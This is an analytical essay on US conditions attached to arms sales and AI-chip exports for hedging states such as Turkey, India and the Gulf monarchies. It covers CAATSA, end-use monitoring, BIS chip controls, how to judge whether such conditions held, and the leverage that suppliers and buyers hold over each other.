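# US conditions on arms sales to hedging states, and what they imply for AI partnerships

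## Hedging states, US arms transfers and AI exports

The United States exports more weapons than any other country, and its government often attaches terms to a sale. Some terms govern who may operate the weapon, how the buyer must guard it, and whether the buyer may transfer it. Others restrict the buyer's dealings with third countries. American officials have resisted selling fighter aircraft to governments that also operate a Russian air-defence system or whose phone network comes from a Chinese company. In the last few years they have begun to attach similar terms to exports of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The hardest cases in both trades involve what political scientists call hedging states, governments that want American technology but would rather not give up Russian or Chinese suppliers to get it.

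### Hedging

A hedging state keeps useful security or technology ties with rival great powers at once to avoid depending on one of them. Theorists of international relations long described weaker states as either balancing against a rising power, by arming themselves or joining others against it, or bandwagoning, by taking its side. Scholars increasingly agree that neither term fits how middle-sized states respond to China, according to the Malaysian political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging* (2025).

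Scholars disagree about what hedging is. Kuik (2022) drew several features from the literature: the state avoids rigid commitments, insists on its impartiality, spreads its ties widely, and deliberately takes measures that offset one another. But Haacke and Ciorciari (2022) found the meaning "deeply contested". Some writers use the word for a position between balancing and bandwagoning, and others for a policy of trading with a power while keeping a military fallback against it. For arms sales and chip exports, the label matters less than whether the government buys from, or cooperates with, both sides, which is fairly easy to see.

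An ally, in the strict sense, has promised by treaty to help defend another state. Most hedging states avoid such a promise, but Turkey shows that a state can make one and still hedge. A neutral state stays out of the great powers' quarrels and may keep its distance from both, whereas a hedging state seeks business with both. Kuik has called hedging "neutrality-plus", a search for insurance under uncertainty in which the state tries to reduce its risks, raise its returns and keep a fallback.

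Small and middling states hedge because they cannot know whether a distant protector will help in a crisis, or which power will dominate their region in twenty years. A second supplier gives them an alternative if the first cuts them off, and a better bargaining position in the meantime. In *Theorizing Hedging* (2026), Kuik concludes that outside conditions largely explain when a state starts or stops hedging, and that domestic factors explain which form of hedging it picks. *Between Scylla and Charybdis*, a study of Australian foreign policy, treats hedging as a way of managing risk that the imbalance of power forces on weaker states, often without much long-range calculation.

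The Gulf monarchies rely on American forces for protection, but *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) reports that Saudi Arabia has formed joint ventures with the Chinese technology companies Alibaba and SenseTime and invested in the Chinese AI start-up Zhipu. Turkey belongs to NATO, yet it agreed in 2017 to buy Russia's S-400 air-defence missiles for $2.5 billion. The Stimson Center's *Emerging Trends in the Trump Approach to Security Cooperation* (2026) still lists it as the largest proposed customer for US government arms sales in 2024, with a single $23 billion package. India, whose forces were built around Soviet equipment, signed its own S-400 contract in 2018 while increasing its purchases from American firms. Indonesia negotiated for Russian fighters and Chinese naval vessels, and the United States pressed it to drop both.

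### How an American weapon reaches a foreign buyer

A foreign government can buy American arms by two routes. In a Foreign Military Sale, it buys from the US government, which draws on its own stocks or orders from the manufacturer. In a Direct Commercial Sale, it buys from the company, which needs an export licence from the State Department. Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025* reports that the State Department counted $331.2 billion of sales to foreign customers in fiscal 2025, of which $226.8 billion was commercial. The commercial figure is the value that officials authorised, so actual sales may be lower.

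A government sale moves slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) sets out the steps. The buyer sends a letter of request, usually after long consultation with American officials. A US military agency then works out the price and schedule while other officials decide whether this buyer may have this technology. The two governments' formal agreement is a Letter of Offer and Acceptance, which includes standard terms on how the buyer may use the equipment. Once the buyer signs it and pays a deposit, the agency can place orders. Manufacture, delivery and training follow, and usually take longest. Stimson's analysts add that months or years can pass both before and after the public announcement, that the announced value may far exceed the final price, and that some proposals never go forward. So either side may still be able to reopen a "deal" reported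 in the news, and governments do reopen them.

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 governs US arms sales. It sets conditions on use and resale, and it lets Congress review large transactions before they become final. For most countries, the president must notify Congress 30 days before a sale of major defence equipment worth $14 million or more, or of other defence articles and services worth $50 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026). For NATO members and five close partners (Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel and New Zealand), the notice period is 15 days and the thresholds are higher.

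Congress can then pass a joint resolution to stop the sale, but it has never blocked one this way. The president can veto the resolution, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. In 2019 the Trump administration skipped the waiting period for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Jordan by declaring an emergency. Congress passed three resolutions against them, Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. Secretary of State Marco Rubio used the same emergency power in March 2026 for missiles, radar and F-16 munitions going to the UAE.

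Congress has had more effect before the formal vote. The State Department has long shown large sales to the relevant committees informally, and it generally delays the formal notice while a member objects. The Stimson Center reports that the current administration wants to end this practice. This bargaining can also produce conditions. In 1981 Ronald Reagan got a sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia through the Senate after making written commitments about it, and Congress later passed a law requiring him to certify, before delivery, that those commitments had been met. In 1986 he dropped Stinger missiles from another Saudi package, and the rest survived.

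After delivery, US officials check where exported weapons are and how the buyer uses them, which is called end-use monitoring. For government-to-government sales, the Pentagon does this through a programme called Golden Sentry. Embassy staff confirm that items have arrived, then visit sites and review inventories and records. They check sensitive items, such as certain missiles, more closely. The buyer must also get US permission before any third-party transfer, which means giving or selling a weapon to someone else.

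The Trump administration has been reworking these checks. In a February 2026 executive order, *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy*, the president described arms transfers as "a tool of American foreign policy" and a way to fund more American production. He told officials to write clearer criteria for the closer checks and to plan a lighter process for third-party transfers. In *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities*, the Stimson Center interpreted most of these changes as less regulation.

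Support after the sale creates the longest-lasting tie between buyer and supplier. A modern fighter can fly for thirty years or more, and throughout that time it needs parts, repairs and software updates that come mostly from the country that built it. The Congressional Research Service describes standing arrangements for this, including one in which the buyer pays into a supply pool at the start, then keeps drawing on it and replenishing it. If the supplier stops deliveries, the aircraft can still fly at first, but the fleet shrinks as parts run out. Buyers know this, and Stimson's analysts expect some of them to hesitate over equipment that needs continuing American support from a government they find unpredictable.

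### CAATSA section 231

The United States can also penalize a buyer for weapons it buys from another supplier. Congress passed the Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA) in July 2017, by 419 votes to 3 in the House and 98 to 2 in the Senate, after Russia's interference in the 2016 election and its wars in Ukraine and Syria. Trump signed it on 2 August but complained that it limited his ability to negotiate.

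Section 231 applies to anyone, including a foreign government's procurement agency, who knowingly makes a significant transaction with Russia's defence or intelligence sector. The president must then impose at least five of twelve listed penalties, which include refusing US export licences, stopping large loans from American banks, freezing property and barring executives from the United States. Congress did not define "significant", so the State Department must judge whether an order for spare parts, for example, counts.

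The first version of the waiver was nearly useless because it required the president to certify, among other things, that Russia had made significant efforts to reduce its cyber intrusions. Defence Secretary Jim Mattis asked for relief, with India in mind, and Congress added a second route in the annual defence act of August 2018. The president may now waive the penalties by certifying that the waiver serves US national security and that the purchase will not endanger alliances, military operations or American weapons systems. The president must also certify that the buyer's government is either reducing the Russian share of its arsenal or cooperating with the United States on other matters critical to American strategy. The cooperation condition could cover almost any country that the United States wants to keep as a partner.

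The law covers only purchases from Russia. No equivalent applies to states that buy Chinese weapons or install Chinese telecoms equipment, so American officials who want a partner to limit its ties to China have to negotiate those limits in each deal.

### Chips, compute, weights and access

The same bargaining now takes place over AI, which is sold in several forms. An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which is most of the work in building and running an AI model. Compute is the processing power these chips supply, usually thousands of them together in a data centre. Developers use compute first for training, which adjusts a model to fit a large amount of data, and then for inference, when the finished model answers queries.

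A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored as a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable chips without asking its maker. Model access gives a customer much less, because the customer only sends questions to a model on the provider's servers, and the provider can close the account. The location of a data centre that holds weights therefore matters even when an American company owns it. Winter-Levy notes that a host government would find it easier to steal the weights and could, in the extreme case, seize the site.

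The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, licenses chip exports under the Export Control Reform Act, which passed within the same August 2018 defence act that loosened CAATSA. An ordinary chip licence does not require the notice to Congress that a large arms sale does. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and exporters look up the destination to see whether they need a licence. For advanced AI chips, the groups that matter are those BIS considers risky, especially D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

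The licence requirement depends on the buyer's parent company as well as the destination, so exports to a Chinese company's subsidiary in, for example, Dubai also need a licence. This rule dates from November 2023, and BIS restated it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Exports that need a licence can still be approved. BIS used to presume that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China, but under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) it decides case by case.

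BIS can also change what a country can buy by moving it from one group to another. In July 2026 it put the UAE in a favoured group. The UAE government and a list of approved companies can now receive advanced chips without a licence, but other buyers there still need one, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Four months later BIS began requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because it considers the risk of diversion there too high. Diversion is the passing of a controlled item, or of its use, to a party the supplier did not approve. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the new requirement if the exporter files reports.

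That November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also closed a gap that has no real parallel in the arms trade. A Chinese company did not have to import a chip to use it, since it could rent time on one in a foreign data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply large amounts of compute to companies from China or another embargoed country. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of chip power. At the H200's rated speed that comes to roughly 760 chips, a small installation by current standards. (Readers who open the rule will find "SI", for "super intelligence", where they expect "AI", because an executive order changed the term.)

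US policy on model weights has moved in the opposite direction. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and the November 2026 rule removed the weights category along with most of the rest of the framework. Chips now face a detailed licensing system, while companies largely decide who gets a copy of a model or an account to use one.

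The United States is again selling a scarce technology to states that also deal with its rival. Winter-Levy describes a camp in Washington that would use AI exports to extract political and technological concessions from such states. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET) supports the Gulf partnerships but warns that without lasting American leverage they could turn out "technically American, but strategically unaligned". American officials have decades of experience with this kind of bargain from selling fighter aircraft, missiles and air defence. What did buyers give up for those weapons, for how long, and how much of that experience applies to AI chips and models?

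## What a condition asks for, and what it means for it to hold

US officials attach several kinds of conditions to sales of weapons and chips, and some are far more burdensome for the buyer than others. An exclusivity condition forbids the buyer to acquire a given kind of system from the supplier's rival. A removal condition requires the buyer to remove a rival's equipment, investment or personnel already present. A non-transfer condition forbids the buyer to pass the item, or knowledge of it, to a third party. A protective condition governs how the buyer guards the item, for instance through separate sites, inspections or supplier staff on the premises.

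| Condition | Example | What the partner gives up | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Do not buy Russian air defences | Its choice of suppliers, and the bargaining power a second supplier brings | Usually in public, when the rival's system arrives; less clearly if the purchase is software or a service |
| Removal | Take the Chinese equipment out of your phone network | Something it has already paid for, and some goodwill with the rival | Inspectors can find equipment still in place, but a change of owner may exist only on paper |
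| Non-transfer | Do not let anyone else examine this missile | Resale, and a favour it could do for a friend | Often not at all, unless an inventory or an intelligence agency turns it up |
| Protective | Keep these aircraft on a separate base and admit our inspectors | Some privacy and control on its own soil | At the next inspection, or when it turns the inspectors away |

A hedging state can usually tolerate non-transfer and protective conditions because they don't restrict its relationships with other countries. Exclusivity and removal conditions do, which limits its ability to hedge.

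Buyers in government-to-government sales routinely accept the milder two. Under the U.S. Code's *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles*, the government may not sell a weapon until the buyer has accepted the ban on unapproved transfers and agreed to guard the weapon about as well as the United States would. The Pentagon's Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) turns these requirements into contract language in its *Figure C5.F4. Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*. The form also requires the buyer to admit the end-use inspectors and to use the weapons only for purposes such as self-defence and internal security. The only foreign country it names is Cyprus, where the weapons may not go, and it has no term about buying from Russia or China.

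The legal penalties for breaking the routine terms are limited. Under the U.S. Code, a buyer that commits a substantial violation, by passing on a weapon or failing to guard it, loses American credits and loan guarantees for its arms purchases. Cash sales stop only for unauthorised use, and even then the president can usually allow them to continue by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security. No penalty applies until the president or Congress formally finds a violation. A buyer that pays cash and shows a missile to a friendly third country would therefore lose little under this provision, although officials could still refuse its next request.

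### Before delivery and after it

A partner must meet some conditions before it receives an item and others for as long as it keeps the item. Section 1245 of the defence act for fiscal 2020, which bans transfers of F-35 stealth fighters to Turkey, includes both kinds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Turkey (Türkiye)*, the executive branch can waive the ban 90 days after certifying that Turkey no longer has the Russian S-400, has given credible assurances that it will not reacquire the system, and has not acquired other Russian equipment that would put the F-35's secrets at risk. Inspectors could check whether Turkey still had the S-400 at the time of certification. But the assurance covers later years, and the aircraft might arrive long before anyone learned whether Turkey meant it. Jonah Brody, an analyst at JINSA, an advocacy institute that opposes the sale, writes in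 *After Ankara* (2026) that if Turkey gave the missiles back to Russia, Moscow could return them once the F-35s had arrived.

Before delivery, the supplier can respond to a broken condition simply by keeping the weapon. The DSCA terms let the United States cancel or suspend an order in "unusual and compelling circumstances", provided that it pays what its own contractors are owed at that point. After delivery, the supplier has to withhold spare parts or the next sale, which takes longer to hurt the buyer. In *To arm or to ally?*, Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016) argue that a supplier bears most of the burden of an arms transfer at the start, whereas the burden of an alliance comes later, if the ally is attacked. They add that technology from an advanced weapon can leak into the buyer's own industry, making the buyer less dependent and reducing the supplier's leverage.

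Terms also differ in whether anyone writes them down. Yarhi-Milo and her colleagues note that great powers attach both public and private terms to defence pacts, and they can do the same in arms sales. A private understanding often suits a hedging government, which can drop a Russian contract without humiliating itself at home or insulting Moscow. But outsiders, including most of Congress, cannot tell what the partner promised. Even a public statement can leave this unclear if nobody publishes a text. On 1 December 2026 President Trump spoke about Turkey's S-400s. *Trump says Turkey agreed to get rid of Russian S-400 defenses* (Holland and Pamuk, 2026) reported a promise to dispose of them, while Aviation Week's *Trump Green-Lights F-35s For Turkey* (2026) described a process already under way, reporting that Turkish leaders had told Washington that the country "is getting rid of" them.

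### Four questions

A condition held if the partner met it in substance for as long as it applied, and had a real chance to break it. Four questions help apply this definition to a particular deal.

A signature is conclusive evidence that the partner accepted a condition. A statement by the partner's own government is good evidence, and an American president's account of what the partner said is weaker.

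Whether a state has complied in substance depends on what the condition was for, and a condition may have had more than one purpose. Turkey's S-400 shows how hard this can be to judge. Officials have floated the idea that Turkey might box up the system or move it to Incirlik, an air base in Turkey that American forces use. Brody objects that section 1245 depends on whether Turkey "possesses" the missiles, and that an owner can always uncrate what it owns. This reading of the text is hard to fault. But American officials had worried that Russia might use the S-400 to gather intelligence on the F-35's stealth, and a radar in a crate can't gather any. Returning the missiles to Russia would mean Turkey no longer possessed them, but it would also give Russia a battery it could use against Ukraine.

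Officials do not always state a condition's purpose candidly. Baldwin, in *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice*, observes that politicians have reason to announce modest goals so that they can claim victory later, and argues that scholars should judge a policy by the goals its makers really had. This is sound advice, but it is hard to follow when the negotiating record is secret. When the real goal is in doubt, it is safest to judge the condition against each plausible goal.

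Whether a condition held depends partly on whether compliance lasted. A state can complete a removal in a month, but its duty not to transfer a fighter lasts as long as the fighter exists. For a recent deal, we can say at most that the condition has held so far.

Did Washington enforce the condition or waive it? If the partner complied throughout, enforcement may never have come up. If not, the answer shows whether the partner defeated the condition or the United States abandoned it. The CAATSA sanctions on Turkey's arms-procurement agency show the difference in legal form, since either a waiver or termination brings relief, but only termination is supposed to record compliance. The president can waive the sanctions without showing that Turkey has given up its Russian missiles. To terminate them, as Brody explains, he must report that the agency has stopped the offending activity or taken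 significant, verifiable steps towards stopping.

None of this settles whether the United States was wise to ask. Baldwin separates whether a measure "works" from whether to use it, which depends on its drawbacks and the alternatives. A condition can therefore hold without being worth its drawbacks, or fail despite having been the best option available.

### Four awkward partners

Suppose a government promises not to buy Russian fighters when it has neither the money nor the wish to buy any. It keeps the promise for twenty years, and Washington never has to enforce it. The condition looks successful on acceptance, compliance, duration and enforcement, but it has not changed the government's behavior.

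Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* Other scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements, with little need for punishment, and had concluded that enforcement hardly matters. Downs and his co-authors compared them to a school board member who hears about as few wrong notes in a district that has cut rehearsals as in one that hasn't, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid those they would break. Downs and his co-authors therefore measure the "depth" of an agreement by how far it makes a state depart from what it would have done anyway.

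They also show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each gains if it cheats while the other keeps its word. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, but even a threat to retaliate for ever will protect a cut of only about 37 per cent. These figures do not carry over to arms sales, which exchange a weapon for a change of policy. But more demanding arms sale conditions probably also need more enforcement, so a clean record on routine non-transfer terms is weak evidence that partners will keep exclusivity terms, which require more of them.

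A signed contract with the rival, a deposit, or pilots already in training can show that a partner had a real chance to do otherwise. The promise in the example may still be worth having, because governments change. If a later one wants the Russian fighters and gives them up because of the promise, the condition then starts to affect the partner's choices.

If a partner drops a Russian jet and later buys a Chinese one, whether the condition held depends on its purpose. Indonesia comes close to this case. If Washington wanted to deny Russia the money, which is roughly the logic of CAATSA, the condition held and the Chinese purchase is a separate disappointment. If it wanted to keep a rival's sensors and technicians away from American equipment, the partner has met the letter of the demand, but the Chinese jet poses the same problem. It would be unfair to call the purchase a breach when nobody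 had asked the partner about China, but any claim of success should specify which aim was met.

Suppose an American agency tells a firm to give up its Chinese shares before it can receive AI chips, and the firm sells them to another company with the same ultimate owner. The Emirati AI company G42 has raised a similar question. The firm's accounts now show no Chinese shares. If the aim was to end the owner's stake in Chinese technology, the sale failed, because the owner still holds the shares through the other company, just as Turkey still owns a missile that it keeps in a crate. If the aim was only to separate the people who handle the chips from the people who deal with Chinese firms, the sale may have achieved part of it. Judging that would require knowing who votes the shares now, whether the two companies share managers, and whether a single person could reverse the sale.

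When a partner refuses a condition and forgoes the weapon, the condition has not held, since the partner never accepted it. But Washington has enforced its terms and kept the secrets it feared losing. Scholars of sanctions disagree about how much credit this deserves. The political scientist Robert Pape argued that a target's suffering does not turn its refusal into a success. Baldwin replies that the burden on the target matters too, and borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a man buys a bullet and so forces his enemy to buy a bulletproof vest. Whether the bullet was a good investment depends on the price of the vest. Pape is right on the narrow question of whether the condition succeeded, and such a case should be recorded as "refused". How much the refusal hurt the partner depends on whether another supplier sells a comparable aircraft. The United States also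 loses sales and perhaps a customer.

### The cases nobody records

The known cases are an unrepresentative sample, so the percentage in which the condition held would not be a reliable measure of how often conditions hold in general.

Successful threats are the cases most likely to be missing from the record. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) explains why this happens with sanctions. A government that would rather concede than suffer the penalty will concede when it hears the threat, so nobody imposes the penalty. The sanctions that do take effect fall mostly on governments that have already decided to resist, and these are the ones scholars study. Concessions made under threat leave few traces, because the target does not want its public to know that it gave way and the threatening government often wants to spare an ally embarrassment. The standard database of the time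 covered 116 episodes and put the success rate at 34 per cent. Only five of those episodes ended before sanctions were imposed, and four of the five were complete successes.

Drezner also compared two lists of Russian economic coercion in the 1990s. One had five cases and a 40 per cent success rate. The other, which also counted threats, had 39 cases and a 59 per cent success rate. For a broader test, he turned to American disputes over trade, labour and the environment, where threats are usually public, and found that threats alone won larger concessions than sanctions did. Security bargains, including arms sales, are harder to observe. If a Gulf ministry quietly let a Chinese tender lapse after the American embassy objected, the case might not appear in any list.

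Mangini (2024), in *How effective is trade conditionality?*, points out that states often receive a threat only after some transgression, so others may stay in line to avoid ever receiving one. In the arms trade, this would be a government that does not consider buying Russian missiles because it hopes to buy American jets later. Such restraint might be the policy's most valuable effect, but it would be very hard to distinguish from a lack of interest in the missiles.

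Failures are often missing from the record too. A government that expects intolerable terms may never send Washington a letter of request. Talks can fade out over several years without either side announcing a failure, and officials have little reason to publicise a demand that the other side rejected. Announced deals are those whose terms both sides could accept, and Downs and his co-authors explain why such terms tend to be easy to meet. Baldwin lists five defensible ways to define the full set of cases, ranging from sanctions used or threatened to every situation in which someone could have considered trying to influence another state. He thinks the different biases may even cancel out, though nobody knows whether they do.

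The measured success rate can change with the choice of cases, even if the original partners' conduct stays the same. Suppose the public record contains ten exclusivity conditions, of which four held, for a success rate of 40 per cent. Adding six partners that gave way in private raises the rate to ten out of sixteen, or 63 per cent. Including eight negotiations that failed without becoming public lowers it to ten out of twenty-four, or 42 per cent. Removing three of the ten successes because those partners never planned to buy from the rival leaves seven out of twenty-one, or 33 per cent.

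Baldwin notes that a policy should be compared with what would have happened without it, which may differ from how things stood when officials chose it. If a partner was already moving away from Russian suppliers because their deliveries were late, a condition signed that year will look more effective than it was. If the partner was about to sign with China, a condition that merely kept things as they were achieved a lot. The published history of a deal seldom shows which of these was true. The best evidence is usually a change that closely follows a specific American offer or refusal, especially if the change meant losing money the partner had already spent.

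## When a supplier has leverage over a buyer

American officials have long defended arms sales partly by citing the influence they expect to gain. Once a buyer relies on American equipment, Washington can ask for something in return or threaten to cut off supplies. This works only if the buyer needs the weapon, lacks a good substitute, values the weapon more than whatever Washington wants it to give up, and believes that Washington would really withhold it.

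### Need and substitutes

A halt in missile deliveries would badly hurt a government that expects an attack soon but hardly affect one with quiet borders. Many governments also buy too little for a cutoff to matter to them. The Cato Institute's *Risky Business*, a 2018 study that argues for far fewer sales, counted as many as 112 countries that bought less than $100 million of American arms between 2002 and 2016.

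A threatened buyer may also try to become less dependent on its supplier. *Arming Strategies and State Behavior* (Jenkins 2019) describes a trade-off between autonomy and military effectiveness. Weapons designed to work together fight better, and the original seller is best placed to keep them running. But that seller can also stop supporting them, so a state that fears abandonment in a crisis buys from several suppliers and accepts a less effective force. Jenkins found that states with good reason to fear a threat were more likely to diversify. *The Strategic Logic of Arms Purchasing*, a dissertation with case studies that include Iran, Iraq and Finland, also concludes that buyers weigh their need for weapons against the dependence that comes with them. The governments that most need American weapons may therefore try hardest to avoid relying on them.

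How hard would it be to go elsewhere? Christian Catrina listed what makes a buyer dependent in *Arms Transfers and Dependence* (1988), and the Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) adopts the list with small changes:

- the threat the buyer perceives, and whether it calls for new weapons or for keeping existing ones ready;
- how much the buyer makes at home, and how quickly it could make more;
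- how many suppliers it already uses;
- whether other suppliers are open to it, which depends on how many producers make the weapon, on the buyer's money, ideological flexibility and diplomatic isolation, and on whether its forces could convert to a new system;
- whether it can manage parts, training, maintenance and overhaul without the original seller, and fit another country's equipment into what it has.

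Hedging reduces dependence on several of these counts, partly because crews who have already learned one foreign system can probably learn another. Dependence also varies with the type of weapon, since many countries make rifles but very few can build a stealth fighter.

"If We Don't Sell It, Someone Else Will", a Stimson Center paper, tests a claim that officials often cite as a reason not to restrict arms sales. It examines two countries that had lost American supplies, one of which was Pakistan. The United States repeatedly cut arms to Pakistan, notably over its nuclear programme and its military coups. Pakistan bought almost nothing from the Soviet Union, the only other seller with comparable equipment, because switching sides during the Cold War was so difficult. It bought more from China during American suspensions, and China has supplied over 40 per cent of its arms imports since the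 1960s. But for decades the Chinese weapons were mostly too simple to replace what the United States had withheld, and Pakistan made narrow concessions to keep its American F-16 fighters supplied. More recently, China has begun to sell Pakistan advanced systems, and the two countries build the JF-17 fighter together.

When Turkey could not buy American weapons, it turned overwhelmingly to other NATO members, with the Russian S-400 as the exception. It had organised its training and maintenance around NATO equipment. But its European suppliers sometimes restricted sales too, and the American embargo of 1975 to 1978, which followed Turkey's occupation of part of Cyprus, led it to invest in its own arms industry. The share of its equipment bought abroad later fell from 70 to 30 per cent.

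In both cases other suppliers stepped in, usually with something less suitable, and over time the buyer became better at doing without American weapons. Cutting off a buyer therefore seems to reduce the supplier's leverage over it. The Turkish case also shows that a supplier can have little influence over a buyer that depends on it. Stimson's analysts could not identify what Washington had gained from Turkey's dependence, since Turkey kept defying American wishes over Syria, Russia and Greece.

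Stimson's analysts also point out that the saying contradicts the usual case for arms sales, which is that they give Washington influence over the buyer. If a buyer can easily go to Moscow or Beijing, American weapons never gave Washington much influence over it. Both claims can be true of different buyers, or of the same buyer in different decades, but officials who make both about one sale ought to explain how. The saying also depends on the assumption that a rival would gain reliable influence from its weapons when the United States has not.

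Wider data suggest that buyers rarely switch suppliers unless forced to. Mehrl (2025), in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town*, found no support in global data for the idea that new leaders cut orders from existing suppliers. Kuo and Spindel (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Arms Embargoes*, found that embargoes are among the few events that push states to change suppliers, and that UN and EU embargoes rarely stop a country from getting conventional weapons, partly because middlemen resell them. Bove and Böhmelt (2021), in *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, found that arms imports rise in the countries around an embargoed state at war, which suggests that exporters send weapons through its neighbours. These results probably understate the leverage of a supplier of advanced aircraft, because a supported fleet of jets is much harder to get than smuggled rifles and ammunition.

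Supporters of arms sales argue that even sharing technology can keep a buyer dependent. *The Case Against Arms Embargos, Even for Saudi Arabia*, an article in War on the Rocks, notes that buyers usually receive hardware or blueprints, but seldom the expertise they would need to compete at the high end. When Poland chose the F-16 in 2003, the deal included more than $6 billion in direct offsets, which are investments and work that the seller promises to the buyer's economy. The offsets were worth 170 per cent of the programme, and a government would think twice before putting them at risk. Yarhi-Milo and her co-authors worry that technology will instead leak into the buyer's industry and make the buyer less dependent. Turkey's factories are evidence for their view, although Turkey built them because of an embargo.

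### What the buyer has to give up

Even a dependent buyer may refuse a demand that threatens something it cares about more. The Cato Institute study argues that leaders respond far more to national security and their own survival in office than to outside pressure. It adds that arms sales can influence only governments that might change their policy if offered enough in return, not those that already agree with Washington or never will.

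One of its examples comes from the Reagan administration. Members of Congress resented countries that took American aid and voted against the United States at the United Nations, so they authorised the president to reduce those countries' aid. The administration cut aid in about twenty cases in 1987 and 1988, and a later analysis found no link between the cuts and the recipients' votes. UN votes are a hard test of leverage because a government that changes its vote under pressure does so publicly, but the same is true of a government that cancels a Russian arms contract.

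Advocates of cutting off arms sales can also doubt that doing so will change a buyer's policy. Miller and Binder (2019), in *The Case for Arms Embargoes Against Uncooperative Partners*, supported withholding weapons from Saudi Arabia but advised against using an embargo to force a policy change because it was unlikely to work. Their case for an embargo does not depend on Saudi Arabia giving way, since a supplier may simply not want to be involved.

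Stimson's analysts expect few buyers to leave over narrow suspensions and tailored conditions, but many more to leave over demands that conflict with their core interests. How burdensome an exclusivity condition is depends on why the partner wants the rival's system. A government that wants Russian missiles to improve its bargaining position gives up less by dropping them than one that expects to need them in a war.

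### The buyer's leverage over the supplier

A threat to withhold weapons has no effect if the buyer expects Washington to back down. Saudi Arabia's war in Yemen is the clearest example in the Cato Institute's *2022 Arms Sales Risk Index* (2023). The index quotes the former CIA analyst Bruce Riedel as saying that the Saudi air force could not keep its aircraft flying without American personnel and contractors. Few buyers have ever been so dependent. After Saudi air strikes killed hundreds of people, Washington still approved more radar and precision-guided weapons, reasoning that better equipment would harm fewer civilians. Saudi Arabia could not have replaced American weapons during the war, but the United States was unwilling to withhold them.

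*Arms for influence?* (Spindel, 2023) uses American archives to study how junior partners exploit this reluctance. In what Spindel calls loyalty coercion, a partner claims that a great power is abandoning or mistreating it, to get the great power to send more weapons to prove otherwise. The tactic requires a great power that believes letting down one friend will frighten others, and an audience whose opinion the great power cares about. It usually works only for a partner with a record of loyalty.

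Taiwan was firmly anti-communist and had offered its bases for the war in Vietnam. When Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger opened relations with mainland China in the early 1970s, American officials wanted to wind down arms sales to Taiwan, and Taiwanese leaders repeatedly told them that this was no way to treat an ally. In December 1972 Washington approved a year-and-a-half-old request to build F-5E fighters on the island. Kissinger said that the United States did not need Taiwan, and that the problem was how other friendly countries would see a sudden reversal. Arms sales to Taiwan rose from $139.4 million in 1977 to $209 million in 1980, the year after the United States moved its formal recognition to Beijing. Fear of alarming allies was probably not the only reason, since Taiwan also had many supporters in Congress, which wrote continued arms supplies into the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979.

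Pakistan tried the same tactic and failed. General Ayub Khan, who later became president, warned an American official in 1955 that he could not trust American promises and that governments across the Middle East were watching. Pakistan also courted China, signing trade, border and civil aviation agreements with it in 1963, and Ayub threatened to realign if Washington did not send more weapons. Pakistan asked for the F-104 fighter seven times between 1959 and 1961 before it got one. The United States imposed an embargo on Pakistan after Pakistan's 1965 war with India, even though the two countries were still allies.

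A hedging state resembles Pakistan more than Taiwan. It cannot credibly claim loyalty, so it has to hint that it might switch suppliers, and Spindel shows that this sometimes works. In the mid-1960s King Hussein of Jordan often raised the possibility of taking Soviet weapons, and Washington armed Jordan partly for fear of losing it. All of these cases come from the Cold War, and Spindel leaves open how often partners have switched suppliers. If they seldom do, great powers could safely ignore many such threats.

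Cohen and Hoffman (2023) argue in *Many Arms and Little Influence in the Middle East* that buyers in the region now have more influence over Washington than Washington has over them. They call this reverse leverage and describe two sources of it. The first is shared operations. Weapons come with training, maintenance and joint exercises, so the safety of American forces begins to depend on the partner's success, and the partner can ask for more. In 2022, for example, the United States sent Patriot interceptors to Saudi Arabia after Houthi rebels attacked bases there that housed American troops. The second is a partner's ties to a rival or another ally of the United States, which the partner can use to make Washington anxious. Cohen and Hoffman think Gulf governments know that Russia and China could not replace the United States, and that re-equipping with their weapons would be enormously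 expensive. If so, the threat to leave is largely a bluff that Washington has chosen not to challenge.

Cohen and Hoffman's statistical evidence is weaker than their cases. The Cato Institute scores countries from 1 to 100 for the risk of selling them weapons, based on corruption, instability, treatment of citizens and involvement in conflict. Cohen and Hoffman reason that if arms sales gave Washington leverage, its biggest customers should have become less risky over five years. They found that the top three fifths of buyers had become riskier, the top fifth by more than 2 points.

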